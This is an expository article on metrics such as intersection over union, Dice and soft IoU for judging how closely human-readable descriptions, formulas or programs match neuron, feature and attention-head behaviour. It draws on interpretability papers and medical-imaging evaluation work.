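# Choosing metrics to judge whether a human-readable surrogate matches a neural network component

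## Surrogates, components and the overlap scores that compare them

Interpretability research studies what the inside of a trained neural network computes. A common method takes one part of the network, the *component*, and describes it with something a person can read, the *surrogate*. A *fidelity metric* then gives a single number for how closely the surrogate's predictions agree with the component's recorded behaviour on a set of inputs. That recorded behaviour is the *reference*, and it counts as correct even where it looks senseless to a human reader.

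An overlap score matters most to people who did not help produce it. A researcher who has spent a week on one neuron has looked at hundreds of its activations and knows roughly where the description fails. An *auditor*, who must accept or reject a claimed match without having built the surrogate, may have little more than the description and its score. That score is often *intersection over union* (IoU), which the field borrowed from image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels of a picture belong to an object.

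### Components and their stand-ins

The simplest component is a neuron, also called a unit. In a convolutional network, long the standard design for image models, each neuron produces a small map of numbers showing how strongly it responds to each region of the picture. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows a unit that detects table lamps in a network trained to recognise places, and another that detects bicycle wheels in a network trained to recognise objects.

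Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. To get around this, researchers train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to re-express a layer's activity as a large set of directions, called learned features, in the hope that each one stands for one thing. In a language model, a feature has a value at every token, the word or word fragment that the model processes as one unit. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that responds to the string "54".

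An attention head in a transformer language model produces a table of weights between pairs of tokens, which set how much each token draws on the others. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) includes an excerpt from the table for a head in the first layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On a sentence about a smiling girl called Lily, almost every token attends to itself with a weight of about 0.97 or more.

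The surrogates also come in three kinds. A label is a word, phrase or sentence, such as "table lamp" or, for the feature above, a wordy description of 54 as a year, time or number connected with events. Boggust and colleagues would replace that description with a short structured expression that matches only the exact string. A logical formula joins labels with AND, OR and NOT. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes unit 483 of an image network as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A program is executable code. Hayes and colleagues ask a language model to write Python functions that take a sentence and return a whole attention table. For the GPT-2 head just described, a few lines that put each token's full weight on itself would be a reasonable first approximation.

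These surrogates leave different amounts to judgement. A program can be run as it is, and a formula can be run once someone has marked where concepts such as water and blue appear in the inputs. But a label in ordinary English predicts nothing until a person or a model decides whether it applies to each input, so the label's score partly measures how well that judge decides. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) lists the judges in use: existing labelled data, crowdworkers, models that supply the labels, and image or text generators that produce new examples from the label itself. An auditor who sees only "IoU 0.4" should ask which of these was used.

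### Turning both sides into arrays

The component's behaviour and the surrogate's predictions must be in the same form before a match can be scored. For image neurons, the usual method comes from *Network Dissection*. Bau and colleagues record a unit's activations at every position in every image of a large data set and find the *activation threshold*, the value that only the top 0.5% exceed. They enlarge the unit's coarse activation map to the size of the image by interpolation and mark every pixel above the threshold as active, which gives a mask of ones and zeros. The surrogate's mask is the same size, with a one wherever human annotators marked the concept, such as a lamp. If the surrogate is a formula, the computer combines the masks of the individual concepts pixel by pixel, using the formula's AND, OR and NOT.

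*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses a segmentation model, rather than people, to draw the second mask for any concepts the user lists. The method therefore doesn't depend on the few data sets with pixel-level annotation. But when the segmentation model draws a lamp badly, the error counts against the surrogate "lamp".

The same method works for text, where a cell can be a token or an entire input. Mu and Andreas also studied a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Each cell there was a pair of sentences, and it counted as active if the neuron's value was above zero. The size of the cell changes what the score measures. If each cell is a picture, the label "lamp" matches a neuron perfectly when the neuron is active in all the pictures with lamps and in no others. If each cell is a pixel, the same label scores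 lower if the neuron responds only to the lampshade.

For an attention head, the array is the table of attention weights, with a row and a column for every token. Each row sums to 1, and in a model like GPT-2 half the table is zero because a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The weights are graded, so the counts defined below do not apply directly. Hayes and colleagues use a graded version, soft IoU, which has its own peculiarities and is discussed separately later.

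### Counting agreement

With two masks side by side, every cell falls into one of four groups:

- true positive (TP): the surrogate predicts activity and the component is active;
- false positive (FP): the surrogate predicts activity and the component is inactive;
- false negative (FN): the surrogate predicts nothing and the component is active;
- true negative (TN): the surrogate predicts nothing and the component is inactive.

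Four scores follow from these counts.

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of predicted activations that are real.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real activations that the surrogate predicts.
- IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN), the cells where both masks have a one, divided by the cells where at least one of them does.
- Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which machine-learning papers usually call F1.

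None of the four scores uses true negatives, so adding a thousand pictures on which the surrogate predicts no activity and the component shows none would not change any of them.

So far the component has been the reference. One can instead treat the concept as the truth and ask how well the neuron detects it, which is how Bau and colleagues described their score. This swaps false positives with false negatives, and therefore precision with recall, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out. Published work uses both conventions. IoU and Dice are the same under either one because they add the two kinds of error together. An auditor who reads "precision 0.9" needs to know whether the component or the concept was the reference.

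Oikarinen and colleagues use a small example to show which labels each score distinguishes. It has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on only the first three, so the right label is "pet". The table gives the scores of four candidate labels, with Dice added.

| Label | TP | FP | FN | Recall | Precision | IoU | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
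| dog | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Recall is 1 for both "pet" and "animal", since both labels cover everything the neuron responds to. Precision is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat", since the neuron activates whenever one of them applies. Only IoU and Dice distinguish "pet" from all the other labels, because a missed activation or a falsely predicted one lowers them below 1.

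Perhaps the most common way to check a neuron's label is to show people the inputs that activate the neuron most and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this procedure measures only recall, so it misses inputs that fit the label but don't activate the neuron. IoU counts those inputs, and it is one of the few metrics that pass the wider tests in their paper, which come up again in the discussion of rarely active components.

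What IoU does lose is the direction of the error. The three scores are tied together by a simple relation:

1 / IoU = 1 / precision + 1 / recall − 1

So an IoU of 0.5 can belong to "animal", which has perfect recall but is wrong in half its predictions, or to a label that is never wrong but misses half of the cases where the component responds. If an auditor cares about the component because it responds to something dangerous, the first label only raises false alarms, while the second leaves half of the cases undescribed. Precision and recall together distinguish the two labels, and both use the same counts as IoU.

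### Why Dice adds nothing to IoU

Papers sometimes report Dice next to IoU as if it were a second opinion. For one pair of masks it is the same opinion on another scale. Divide the top and bottom of the Dice formula by TP + FP + FN. The top becomes 2 IoU. The bottom is (TP + FP + FN) + TP, so it becomes 1 + IoU. Hence

Dice = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU)

and, going back, IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice). The right-hand side rises steadily as IoU rises, so whichever of two surrogates wins on IoU also wins on Dice. The table above bears this out: "dog" beats "animal" and "animal" beats "cat" in both columns.

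Dice is always larger than IoU except at 0 and 1, and the gap peaks at about 0.17 when IoU is near 0.41. A surrogate with a Dice score of 0.67 is exactly as good as one with an IoU of 0.5, though a casual reader may think it is better. Pang and Zhao (2026) caution in *From Formulas to Protocols* that the identity relating the two scores holds when both come from the same counts, but generally breaks when each score is averaged separately over many images. The averages can then even rank two models differently.

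These mistakes have a longer history in medical imaging. In *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024) warn against pairing Dice with IoU for the reason just given. They also report that three of 138 biomedical image analysis competitions had unknowingly ranked their entrants with two versions of one metric. A metric's name can also mislead. A well-known 2018 cell segmentation challenge published a score built on "precision" but defined it as TP / (TP + FP + FN), which is IoU, and influential later papers adopted the mislabelled term. Because of such errors, it is safest to ask for the TP, FP and FN counts.

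### How IoU came into interpretability

*Network Dissection* scored every unit in an image network as if it were a segmentation program. The network had been trained to classify scenes or objects, not to outline them, but a thresholded activation map is a mask, and segmentation researchers already had a score for comparing masks. Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, a set of images labelled with objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes, and tested each unit against each of its roughly 1,200 concepts. For each pairing, they summed the intersections and the unions over the data set and divided the first total by the second to get the IoU. They then assigned each unit the concept with the highest IoU and counted the unit as a detector if that IoU was above 0.04.

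That cut-off is low, since by the relation above a label whose precision and recall are both one in thirteen has an IoU of exactly 0.04. Part of the reason is that the activation threshold makes about 0.5% of positions active whatever the concept. If lamps filled 5% of the pixels, even a neuron active only on lamps could not score much above 0.1. Bau and colleagues wanted to compare whole networks by counting detectors. The exact cut-off hardly mattered for that because moving it left the order of the networks stable, but someone judging a single label cannot rely on that stability.

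For the last convolutional layer of one network, human raters found that 71% of the automatic labels described the image patches that activated the unit most, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. This is a respectable result, but the check again used highly activating examples, which can't be used to distinguish the label "pet" from "animal".

Mu and Andreas kept IoU as the score but allowed surrogates to be logical formulas that combine several concepts. Suppose a neuron is active at the first three of six locations. A concept present at locations one, two, five and six has an IoU of 2/5, and a concept present at one, two and four has an IoU of 2/4. Joining them with AND leaves only locations one and two, which raises the IoU to 2/3. OR can also help, by covering activations that a single label misses. There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas built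 them up step by step, keeping the ten with the highest IoU at each length. For 512 units of an image network, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. For unit 106, the best single label was "bullring", whose IoU of 0.05 was low but passed the 2017 threshold. A formula of ten concepts reached 0.17 and showed that the label was far too narrow, because the unit responds to sports grounds in general, except football fields.

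IoU is still in use. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, call it an established metric and use it to search for the best formula of a given length, with a guarantee that no better one exists. Where concepts overlap, 10–40% of the formulas from the older step-by-step search were not the best available. Average scores in La Rosa and Gilpin's open-vocabulary study are modest, from about 0.07 for a neuron's strongest activations to about 0.22 for its weakest. Hayes and colleagues cite *Network Dissection* as their precedent for scoring programs against attention heads, and they report medians as high as 0.70.

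The overlap scores may not show that the programs are much better surrogates than the formulas, because an almost empty description can have a high IoU. In the sentence-pair experiment of Mu and Andreas, unit 473 has by far the highest IoU of the four neurons in the main display, 0.586. Its formula is roughly that the first sentence contains a noun and the second does not contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", which is true of nearly any pair of sentences. Mu and Andreas marked the unit "unclear". A formula that is true of every input has an IoU equal to the neuron's *prevalence*, the share of inputs on which the neuron is active, so even an empty description scores above 0.5 for a neuron that is active more than half the time.

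## Choosing what to count, so that small parts are not lost

A surrogate can also reach a high IoU by describing what a component does most of the time and leaving out the rest. How much the omission lowers the score depends on what is counted. The metrics so far weight every cell equally, whether it is a pixel, a token or a whole input. But a component's activity can also be counted in larger units. An *event* is one unbroken run of active tokens, which counts once whatever its length. A *trigger* is one distinct kind of input that activates the component. Neurons often have several triggers. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found averages of about 2.2 to 5.5 distinct concepts per neuron in the examined layers of three language models.

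Take an invented feature that is active on 2,000 tokens of a test corpus.

| Trigger | Events | Tokens per event | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| computer code | 20 | 95 | 1,900 |
| four-digit years | 75 | 1 | 75 |
| requests to delete a log | 5 | 5 | 25 |

Suppose three surrogates each describe some of these triggers perfectly and never predict activity anywhere else. Their scores depend heavily on the unit.

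| Surrogate | IoU by token | IoU by event | Average recall over triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| code | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| code or years | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| code or log requests | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

All three surrogates look excellent when scored by token. Counting events shows that "code" misses most of the occasions on which the feature activates, because years are short but frequent. The event count is much less sensitive to missing log requests, which are both short and infrequent, so leaving them out lowers the score of "code or years" by only 0.05. The average over triggers does drop, but it is the same for the last two surrogates, even though an auditor would hardly consider a missed year and a missed request to delete a log equally serious.

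### Missed tumours behind good scores

Medical imaging has the same problem, since a scan may show one large tumour and several small ones, and the doctor needs to know about all of them. Reinke and colleagues give an example with three objects. A prediction that finds only one of them has a Dice score of 0.92 (an IoU of about 0.85), while a prediction that finds all three but matches their pixels less well has a Dice score of 0.79 (an IoU of about 0.65). In their brain-tumour example, a program's recall is 0.94 when counted by voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) and 0.50 when counted by lesion.

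Jaus, Seibold and colleagues (2025), in *Every Component Counts*, propose a family of scores called CC-Metrics to correct this. CC stands for "connected component", the image-analysis term for one unbroken blob, and does not refer to components of a neural network. The method divides a scan into one region per reference tumour, made up of the points closer to that tumour than to any other. It then computes an ordinary score such as Dice inside each region and averages the results, which gives every tumour the same weight. In an example where the prediction misses the smallest of three tumours, Dice is 98% and the CC version is 66%.

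The gap is also large on real scans. Jaus and colleagues used a data set with about ten metastases per patient. Deleting the ten smallest metastases from a perfect prediction barely changed ordinary Dice. Of the four segmentation models they trained, the best scored 67.5 on ordinary Dice but 47.4 on the CC version, which counts each metastasis equally. UNETR scored higher than DynUNet on ordinary Dice (41.6 to 33.5) but lower on the CC version (28.0 to 30.5). On a second data set, with about two metastases per patient, the two metrics agreed to within 0.1 points for every model. So the choice matters little when there are few objects, and an auditor with good reason to think that a component has a single trigger can probably count tokens.

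### Missing and merged objects

Predictions on real scans mix many errors, so it is hard to tell which ones affect a score. For each test, Pang and Zhao generated 300 synthetic reference masks from simple shapes such as squares and thin lines. They then altered the prediction in one respect at a time, so that any change in the score comes from that one error.

When the prediction got the large shape right but left out a separate square of 8 by 8 pixels, IoU was still 0.973. IoU fell even less, to 0.994, when Pang and Zhao joined two equal squares with a bridge one pixel wide, so that the prediction contained one object where the reference had two.

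Event-level scores, which compare whole objects, fell much further, but how far depended on the rule for pairing predicted objects with real ones, so these scores are hard to interpret without knowing the rule. If a pair counts only when its IoU exceeds 0.5, the bridged prediction scores 0, because the merged shape is slightly more than twice the size of either square. If each object can be paired only once, the merged shape pairs with one square and leaves the other unpaired, which gives 0.331. If every object is paired with its nearest neighbour, both squares pair with the merged shape and the score is 0.497.

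Object scores can also be higher than IoU. When the prediction lost one of the two equal squares, IoU was 0.500 and all the object scores were 0.667. This is only a difference of scale, because the object scores average over the objects on both sides, two in the reference and one in the prediction. Here that makes them a Dice score counted in objects, and a Dice score of 0.667 is equivalent to an IoU of 0.5.

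In text, a surrogate for "words inside quotation marks" would merge two quotations into one object if it also marked the "he said" between them. The opposite error is to split one event into pieces. *DANCE* (2026), a paper on detecting events in brain recordings, points out that an F1 score counted sample by sample does not penalise this error. Neither error matters much if the claim under audit is about which inputs activate the component, but either can refute a claim that the component activates once per quotation.

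Counting events can also give a poor surrogate a high score. Researchers who test seizure detectors often count a seizure as found if the prediction overlaps it at all. As *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025) explains, a program that predicts a seizure continuously then finds every seizure and may register only one very long false alarm. A surrogate that predicts activity on every token would score equally well under this rule. *SzCORE* (2024), an evaluation framework for seizure detection, recommends reporting both sample-based and event-based scores, and splits events that exceed a maximum length. Both precautions apply to tokens without change.

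### What a missed trigger costs

The size of the loss is easy to work out. Let a component be active on A cells, and let one trigger account for a share q of them. A surrogate misses that trigger completely and is otherwise perfect. Then

- TP = (1 − q)A, the activations from all the other triggers;
- FN = qA, the activations from the missed trigger;
- FP = 0.

Hence

IoU = (1 − q)A / ((1 − q)A + 0 + qA) = 1 − q

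If some inputs belong to two triggers at once, q is the share of activations that only the missed trigger explains.

In one of Pang and Zhao's tests, each reference mask held a small rectangle and another five times as large, so the small one made up a sixth of the target. A prediction that omitted the small rectangle had an IoU of 0.833, which matches the formula (1 − 1/6). A second prediction missed the same number of pixels, spread over both rectangles, and had the same IoU. When both rectangles were weighted equally, the first prediction scored 0.500 and the second 0.700.

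We can't tell from an IoU of 0.98 alone whether a surrogate is slightly inaccurate everywhere or has missed an entire trigger that accounts for 2% of the activations.

The same problem arises with false positives. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) discusses features that appear to track a concept but have arbitrary exceptions, on which another feature activates instead. A surrogate that names the whole concept will wrongly predict activity on the exceptions. If the number of exceptions is a fraction e of the feature's real activations, IoU is 1 / (1 + e), which is again about 0.98 when e is 2%. Because each feature looks coherent by itself, Kim and colleagues have researchers compare similar features in pairs.

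Small parts are even more likely to be lost when IoU also guides the search for a surrogate. Suppose a formula has TP true positives and a union of U cells, and the search tries adding an OR clause for a rare trigger. The clause adds t true positives and f false positives. The new IoU is (TP + t) / (U + f), since the t cells were already in the union as false negatives. The score rises only if t / f is greater than the old IoU. If the formula already scores 0.9, more than 47% of the clause's new predictions must be right. A clause that detects a dangerous trigger but is right only 40% of the time would lower the score, so the search would reject it.

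The step-by-step search of Mu and Andreas could leave out even a perfect clause, because a clause that adds 0.002 would compete for one of ten places with clauses that refine the description of a common trigger.

Rare triggers can still matter, because q only measures how common a trigger is in the test text, which a researcher chose for other reasons. Requests to delete a log are rare on the web but could be routine for a model that administers servers. Someone who wants to misuse a model can also supply a rare trigger as often as they like.

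Basit, Rashid and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis (MS) Lesion Segmentation Models* that patients at a very early stage of MS have only small lesions, so a program that does poorly on small lesions fails when it is needed for early diagnosis. On two scans they examined, a widely used model had a reasonable Dice score of around 0.78 but disproportionately missed small lesions.

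### Scoring the triggers separately

The simplest remedy is to report recall separately for each trigger. For the invented feature, "code or years" has recalls of 1, 1 and 0, and the zero shows which trigger it misses. Lesion studies make a similar split by size. Basit and colleagues sort lesions into four size bands, and *Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* (2026) reports a separate recall for lesions of at most 150 voxels.

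Precision is harder to compute for each trigger, because a false positive doesn't belong to any trigger. Jaus and colleagues assign each false positive to the nearest tumour, but a false positive on a token in a novel isn't near computer code or years in any obvious sense. If the surrogate is a formula or program with separate clauses, one can compute the precision of each clause, but a one-sentence label has only an overall precision.

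Averaging the recalls with equal weight gives a single number for comparing hundreds of surrogates, but it can give small parts too much influence. In *Maximum Matching Accuracy*, a study of how to score programs that outline biological cells, Stillwagon, VandeLoo and Forest (2026) object that with equal weights a tiny unmatched object lowers the score as much as a large, almost correct one. Their own score weights every pixel equally, and it ranked a different model best than existing scores did in up to half of the cases they evaluated. This seems reasonable for cells if the aim is to judge the picture as a whole. The objection also has force for components, since a "trigger" with three activations just above the activation threshold may be just noise. But an auditor looking for a specific danger cares more about whether the surrogate captures a small part than about how well it matches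 overall.

Scores for small groups are also unreliable. The invented feature has only five log requests, so finding or missing one changes the average over triggers by 0.07, as much as finding or missing 380 tokens of code. Finding all five is also weak evidence that the surrogate catches most such requests. If the requests are independent, a surrogate that catches only 55% of them in general would still catch five out of five about one time in twenty. With fifty requests, a surrogate would have to catch 94% in general to have the same chance of catching them all. A report should therefore give the number of events behind each recall, and include more examples of the triggers that matter.

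Building a surrogate to maximise an equally weighted score can have side effects. *Learning to Look Closer* (2025) tried the equivalent for lesions by training segmentation models with a loss that gives each lesion its own term. Recall rose on most of the data sets, but on a set of brain tumours precision dropped so much that the lesion-level F1 score fell.

An auditor can instead weight errors by their consequences. Reinke and colleagues illustrate this with three patients whose disease has severity 0, 1 and 2. One program rates the most severe case as 0, another rates it as 1, and both are right about the other two patients. Both programs have an accuracy of 0.67. Expected cost, a lower-is-better score with a preset penalty for each kind of mistake, is 0.83 for the first program and 0.33 for the second.

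For the invented feature, if a missed token in a log request counts a hundred times as much as any other, the weighted recall is 0.44 for "code or years" and 0.98 for "code or log requests", although "code or years" scored higher on plain IoU. The weight of one hundred is a judgement, and a different weight could reverse the order again. It is better to fix the weights before anyone sees the scores, and to publish the unweighted recalls too.

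### Finding the triggers first

All of these remedies need a list of triggers. In an image, a program can find the separate blobs by checking which marked pixels touch. Triggers can't be separated this way. Two requests to delete a log may share no words and appear in different documents, so someone has to decide which activations belong to the same trigger.

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, automate that decision. For each neuron or feature, they take 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of activations, sort them into five groups by meaning, and have a language model label each group from the 20 excerpts with the strongest activations. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which earlier work had called "possibly monosemantic" (responding to only one concept), received labels about quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

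Kopf and colleagues tested neuron labels by measuring how well a neuron's activation separates text written to fit the label from other text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five labels scored 0.85 on average, while the mean over all five was 0.65. Reporting only the best label would therefore overstate how well we understand the neuron.

The method can also miss the weak or rare triggers at issue here. A trigger that activates the neuron only moderately never gets into the top 1%. One that supplies ten of the 1,000 excerpts will probably end up inside a larger group, because the method always forms five groups, however many triggers exist. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that rare patterns may go undiscovered. Liu and colleagues, who counted concepts per neuron, also start from strongly activating text and warn that the grouping may depend on how diverse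 that text is.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, go further to include unusual cases. They sample from a feature's whole range of activations but favour the sparse parts, where the rare, strong activations are. They then group the inputs by what caused the activation, meaning which earlier features and attention heads contributed to it. This can separate triggers that look alike. But to reduce noise, they first discard any contributor that appears in too small a fraction of the sampled inputs. A rare trigger with its own cause could disappear at that step.

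A quicker check is to read the surrogate's false negatives. A trigger that accounts for 1% of all activations is hard to find among them, but it makes up most of the false negatives if the surrogate misses it and catches nearly all the other activations. In the invented example, all 25 tokens that "code or years" misses are in requests to delete a log. It also helps to group the activations that fit no known trigger and report recall for that group too.

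This works only for triggers that occur in the test text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automatic labelling methods, notes that the choice of corpus determines which features can be scored, and the same must hold for the triggers of a single feature. If an auditor is worried about a kind of input that the corpus lacks, someone has to write or generate examples and record whether the component activates on them.

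## What soft IoU measures when a program imitates an attention head

A trigger is easiest to miss when the component does something else nearly all the time, as many attention heads do. Each token's attention weights must sum to one even when none of the tokens available to it is relevant, and in many heads most of that weight goes to the first token of the text. A program that reproduces only this default can score well on *soft IoU*, the graded version of IoU that Hayes and colleagues use to compare programs with heads.

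### From attention weights to Python programs

A head calculates a raw score for every pair of tokens, and a function called softmax turns each attending token's row of scores into the weights in the attention table. The head uses these weights to average the tokens' *value vectors*, lists of numbers that carry information about each token, and the model adds the result to its representation of the attending token. The attention table contains the weights but not the value vectors, so it doesn't show how much each token contributes to the result. A token with a weight of 0.9 contributes almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero.

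Hayes and colleagues recorded these tables for all 1,664 heads of four language models: BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. They used text from TinyStories, a set of very simple stories, because plain sentences make it easier to isolate what a head does.

They then summarised each head's tables in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, listing pairs of tokens with their weights for several example sentences. In the prompt, they asked a language model for a Python function and suggested looking for positional patterns, such as attending to the previous or first token, and for syntactic ones. They also required that each row sum to 1 and that no token attend to a later one, although BERT reads in both directions and has no such limit. The function could use standard language-processing libraries, for instance to find the verb.

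Hayes and colleagues scored each program by its soft IoU against the real tables and gave zero to any program that failed to run. The language model then revised the best candidate once, after seeing the real and predicted attention for the sentences with the highest and lowest scores. Hayes and colleagues kept whichever version scored higher on held-out sentences. The whole library cost about $150.

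The headline results use the best-scoring program in the library for each head, even if the language model wrote it for another head. The main text reports a mean soft IoU of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, although a table in the appendix gives lower means for the first two (61% and 67%). The programs fit BERT much less well, and most of its heads have low scores.

Hayes and colleagues compare these results with three baselines. "Random token" sends each row's full attention to a randomly chosen token, "random column" sends every row's attention to the same random token, and "uniform" spreads each row evenly over the tokens it can attend to. The best programs beat all three by a wide margin. But none of the baselines always attends to the first token, and all three score poorly on the heads where such a baseline would score well. On a head that sends all its attention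 to the first token of a 20-token sentence, uniform attention scores only about 0.10 and random tokens do about as well on average, while a one-line program that always attends to the first token would score 1.

### Soft IoU as a measure of misplaced attention

To see how much such a program can gain, it helps to rewrite the score. Soft IoU takes the smaller of the two weights in every cell, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the larger weights. Call the head's weight a and the program's weight b. The larger plus the smaller is a + b, and the larger minus the smaller is |a − b|. Since the head's weights and the program's weights each sum to 1 in every row, for one row

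- sum of maxima + sum of minima = 2
- sum of maxima − sum of minima = sum of |a − b| = 2T

T is the *total variation distance* between the two rows, defined as half the sum of the absolute differences. It is the share of the row's attention that the program puts on the wrong tokens. Solving the two equations gives

- sum of minima = 1 − T
- sum of maxima = 1 + T

*Guaranteed Deterministic Bounds on the Total Variation Distance between Univariate Mixtures* (2018) has the same identities for continuous distributions. In a table with n rows, both sums are n times as large, with T now the mean over the rows. The n cancels, which leaves

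soft IoU = (1 − T) / (1 + T)

*Maximally Consistent Sampling and the Jaccard Index of Probability Distributions* (Moulton and Jiang, 2018) uses this relation for a single pair of distributions (the Jaccard index is another name for IoU). The relation holds for attention tables only if the program's rows sum to 1, as the prompt requires.

Soft IoU expresses the average share of misplaced attention on a different scale. A program that scores 0.69 misplaces about 18% of its attention. At 0.74 the share is 15%, at 0.79 it is 12%, and at 0.5 it is a third. Near the top of the scale, each percentage point of misplaced attention lowers soft IoU by about 0.02.

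Reporting precision and recall, a remedy used with binary masks, doesn't help here. Each row of the program has the same total attention as the matching row of the head, so any excess on some tokens is balanced by an equal shortfall on others. Graded precision, graded recall and graded Dice therefore all equal 1 − T, and none of them adds information to soft IoU.

The largest weights also dominate the score. If a head sends a share w of its attention to some set of tokens and a program misplaces only that share, the score is (1 − w) / (1 + w). For w = 0.1 this is 0.818. With a binary mask, missing a tenth of the activations lowers the score by only a tenth. The drop is larger here because the misplaced attention counts both where it should have been and where it went. Still, a program can ignore where a head sends the last 10% of its attention and score above the mean for any of the four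 models.

Soft IoU does not take into account where misplaced attention goes. Suppose a head puts all its weight on the previous token. A program that is always one token off scores close to 0, and so does one that is fifty tokens off, although the first has nearly found the pattern. The Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the weight moved by the distance it moves, would be 1 for the first program's errors and 50 for the second's. *The Wasserstein Distance for Mortality Comparisons* (2026) describes the same contrast for ages at death, where a gap of one year matters less than a gap of fifty. Distance is less meaningful in a sentence. For a head that links pronouns to names, the word beside the right name may be just as wrong as any other, and in that case it is appropriate to ignore distance, as soft IoU does.

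### Another formula with the same name

Soft IoU can also mean something else. Many researchers who train segmentation networks use products in place of minima:

product form = sum of ab / (sum of a + sum of b − sum of ab)

For masks of ones and zeros, the product of two cells equals their minimum, so the product and min/max forms agree. Wang, Ning and Blaschko (2023) prove in *Jaccard Metric Losses* that they also agree when only one mask is binary. They can differ when neither is binary. If the head and the program both have a weight of 0.5 in a single cell, the min/max form gives 1, as it should for a perfect match, but the product form gives 0.25 / (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25) = 1/3. Raising the program's weight to 1 makes the match worse but increases the product form's score to 1/2.

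Dice has the same problem. In *Dice Semimetric Losses* (2023), Wang, Popordanoska and colleagues point out that when the target is 0.5, the usual soft Dice loss is lowest for a prediction of 1. A network trained on it tends to make predictions that are too extreme.

Hayes and colleagues use the min/max form, which is the better choice because it equals 1 only for an exact match. Also, 1 minus the score satisfies the triangle inequality, so two programs that produce almost the same tables must have similar scores on any head. But someone who checks the results with ready-made segmentation code may get the product form without noticing. Wang, Ning and Blaschko mention a popular open-source segmentation project that implements only that form.

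### Three programs for one head

Suppose a hypothetical attention head links pronouns to names. In the sentence "Once Lily lost her ball, she cried", its row for "she" has a weight of 0.9 on "Once" and 0.1 on "Lily". Three programs imitate this head. The first puts all the weight on "Once", the first token. The second puts 0.9 on "Once" but the other 0.1 on "ball". The third puts 0.7 on "Once" and 0.3 on "Lily".

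| Program | First token | Lily | ball | Soft IoU | Product form | Soft IoU without first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact copy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.695 | 1 |
| first token only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0 |
| wrong target | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.818 | 0.681 | 0 |
| right target, wrong split | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.493 | 0.333 |

Soft IoU gives the same score to a program with no rule for pronouns and a program with the wrong rule. The only program that finds the name scores lowest because it moves 0.2 of the attention away from the first token. The product form is even worse because it ranks the program that attends only to the first token above an exact copy of the head.

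This affects which programs a search finds, because Hayes and colleagues select programs with the same score that they report. If the language model first wrote "attend to the first token" and then wrote a version that included the link to the name but got the split wrong, the search would keep the first version. The prompt may also make the link hard to find, because Hayes and colleagues filter for the top 2.5% of attention weights before writing the summary. In a 40-token sentence, that would be about 20 of the 820 cells. If every row looked like the one for "she", all of them would be in the first column. But the sample prompt in the appendix lists weights as low as 0.014, so the filter may be less strict in practice.

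Moulton and Jiang propose a different index that accounts for whether misplaced weight lands on tokens that both the head and the program use. The program that attends only to the first token scores 0.9, the one with the wrong target scores 0.818 and the one with the right target scores 0.8. The index therefore separates the first two programs, but the first token still determines the ranking.

Deleting the first column before scoring works better. The head then has 0.1 on "Lily" and nothing elsewhere. The first two programs don't overlap with it and score 0, while the third scores 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.333. Rows no longer sum to 1 after the deletion, so precision and recall can differ. The third program has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.333 because it picks the right target but gives it three times the head's weight.

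One could also rescale the remaining weights so that each row sums to 1. The third program would then score a perfect 1, which would hide the bad split. Rescaling also gives full weight to rows in which almost no attention remains. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, faced this problem when measuring how widely GPT-2's heads spread their attention. They removed the first token and rescaled, but excluded any token that sent more than 90% of its attention to the first token. For soft IoU, it seems simpler not to rescale and to sum the minima and maxima over all rows, so that rows with little remaining attention contribute little to the score. One can report the average weight on the first token alongside the score, for both the head and the program.

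### How common attention sinks are

The invented head is relevant because real heads also often give much of their attention to a token that contributes little information. Such a token is called an *attention sink*. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of the phenomenon.

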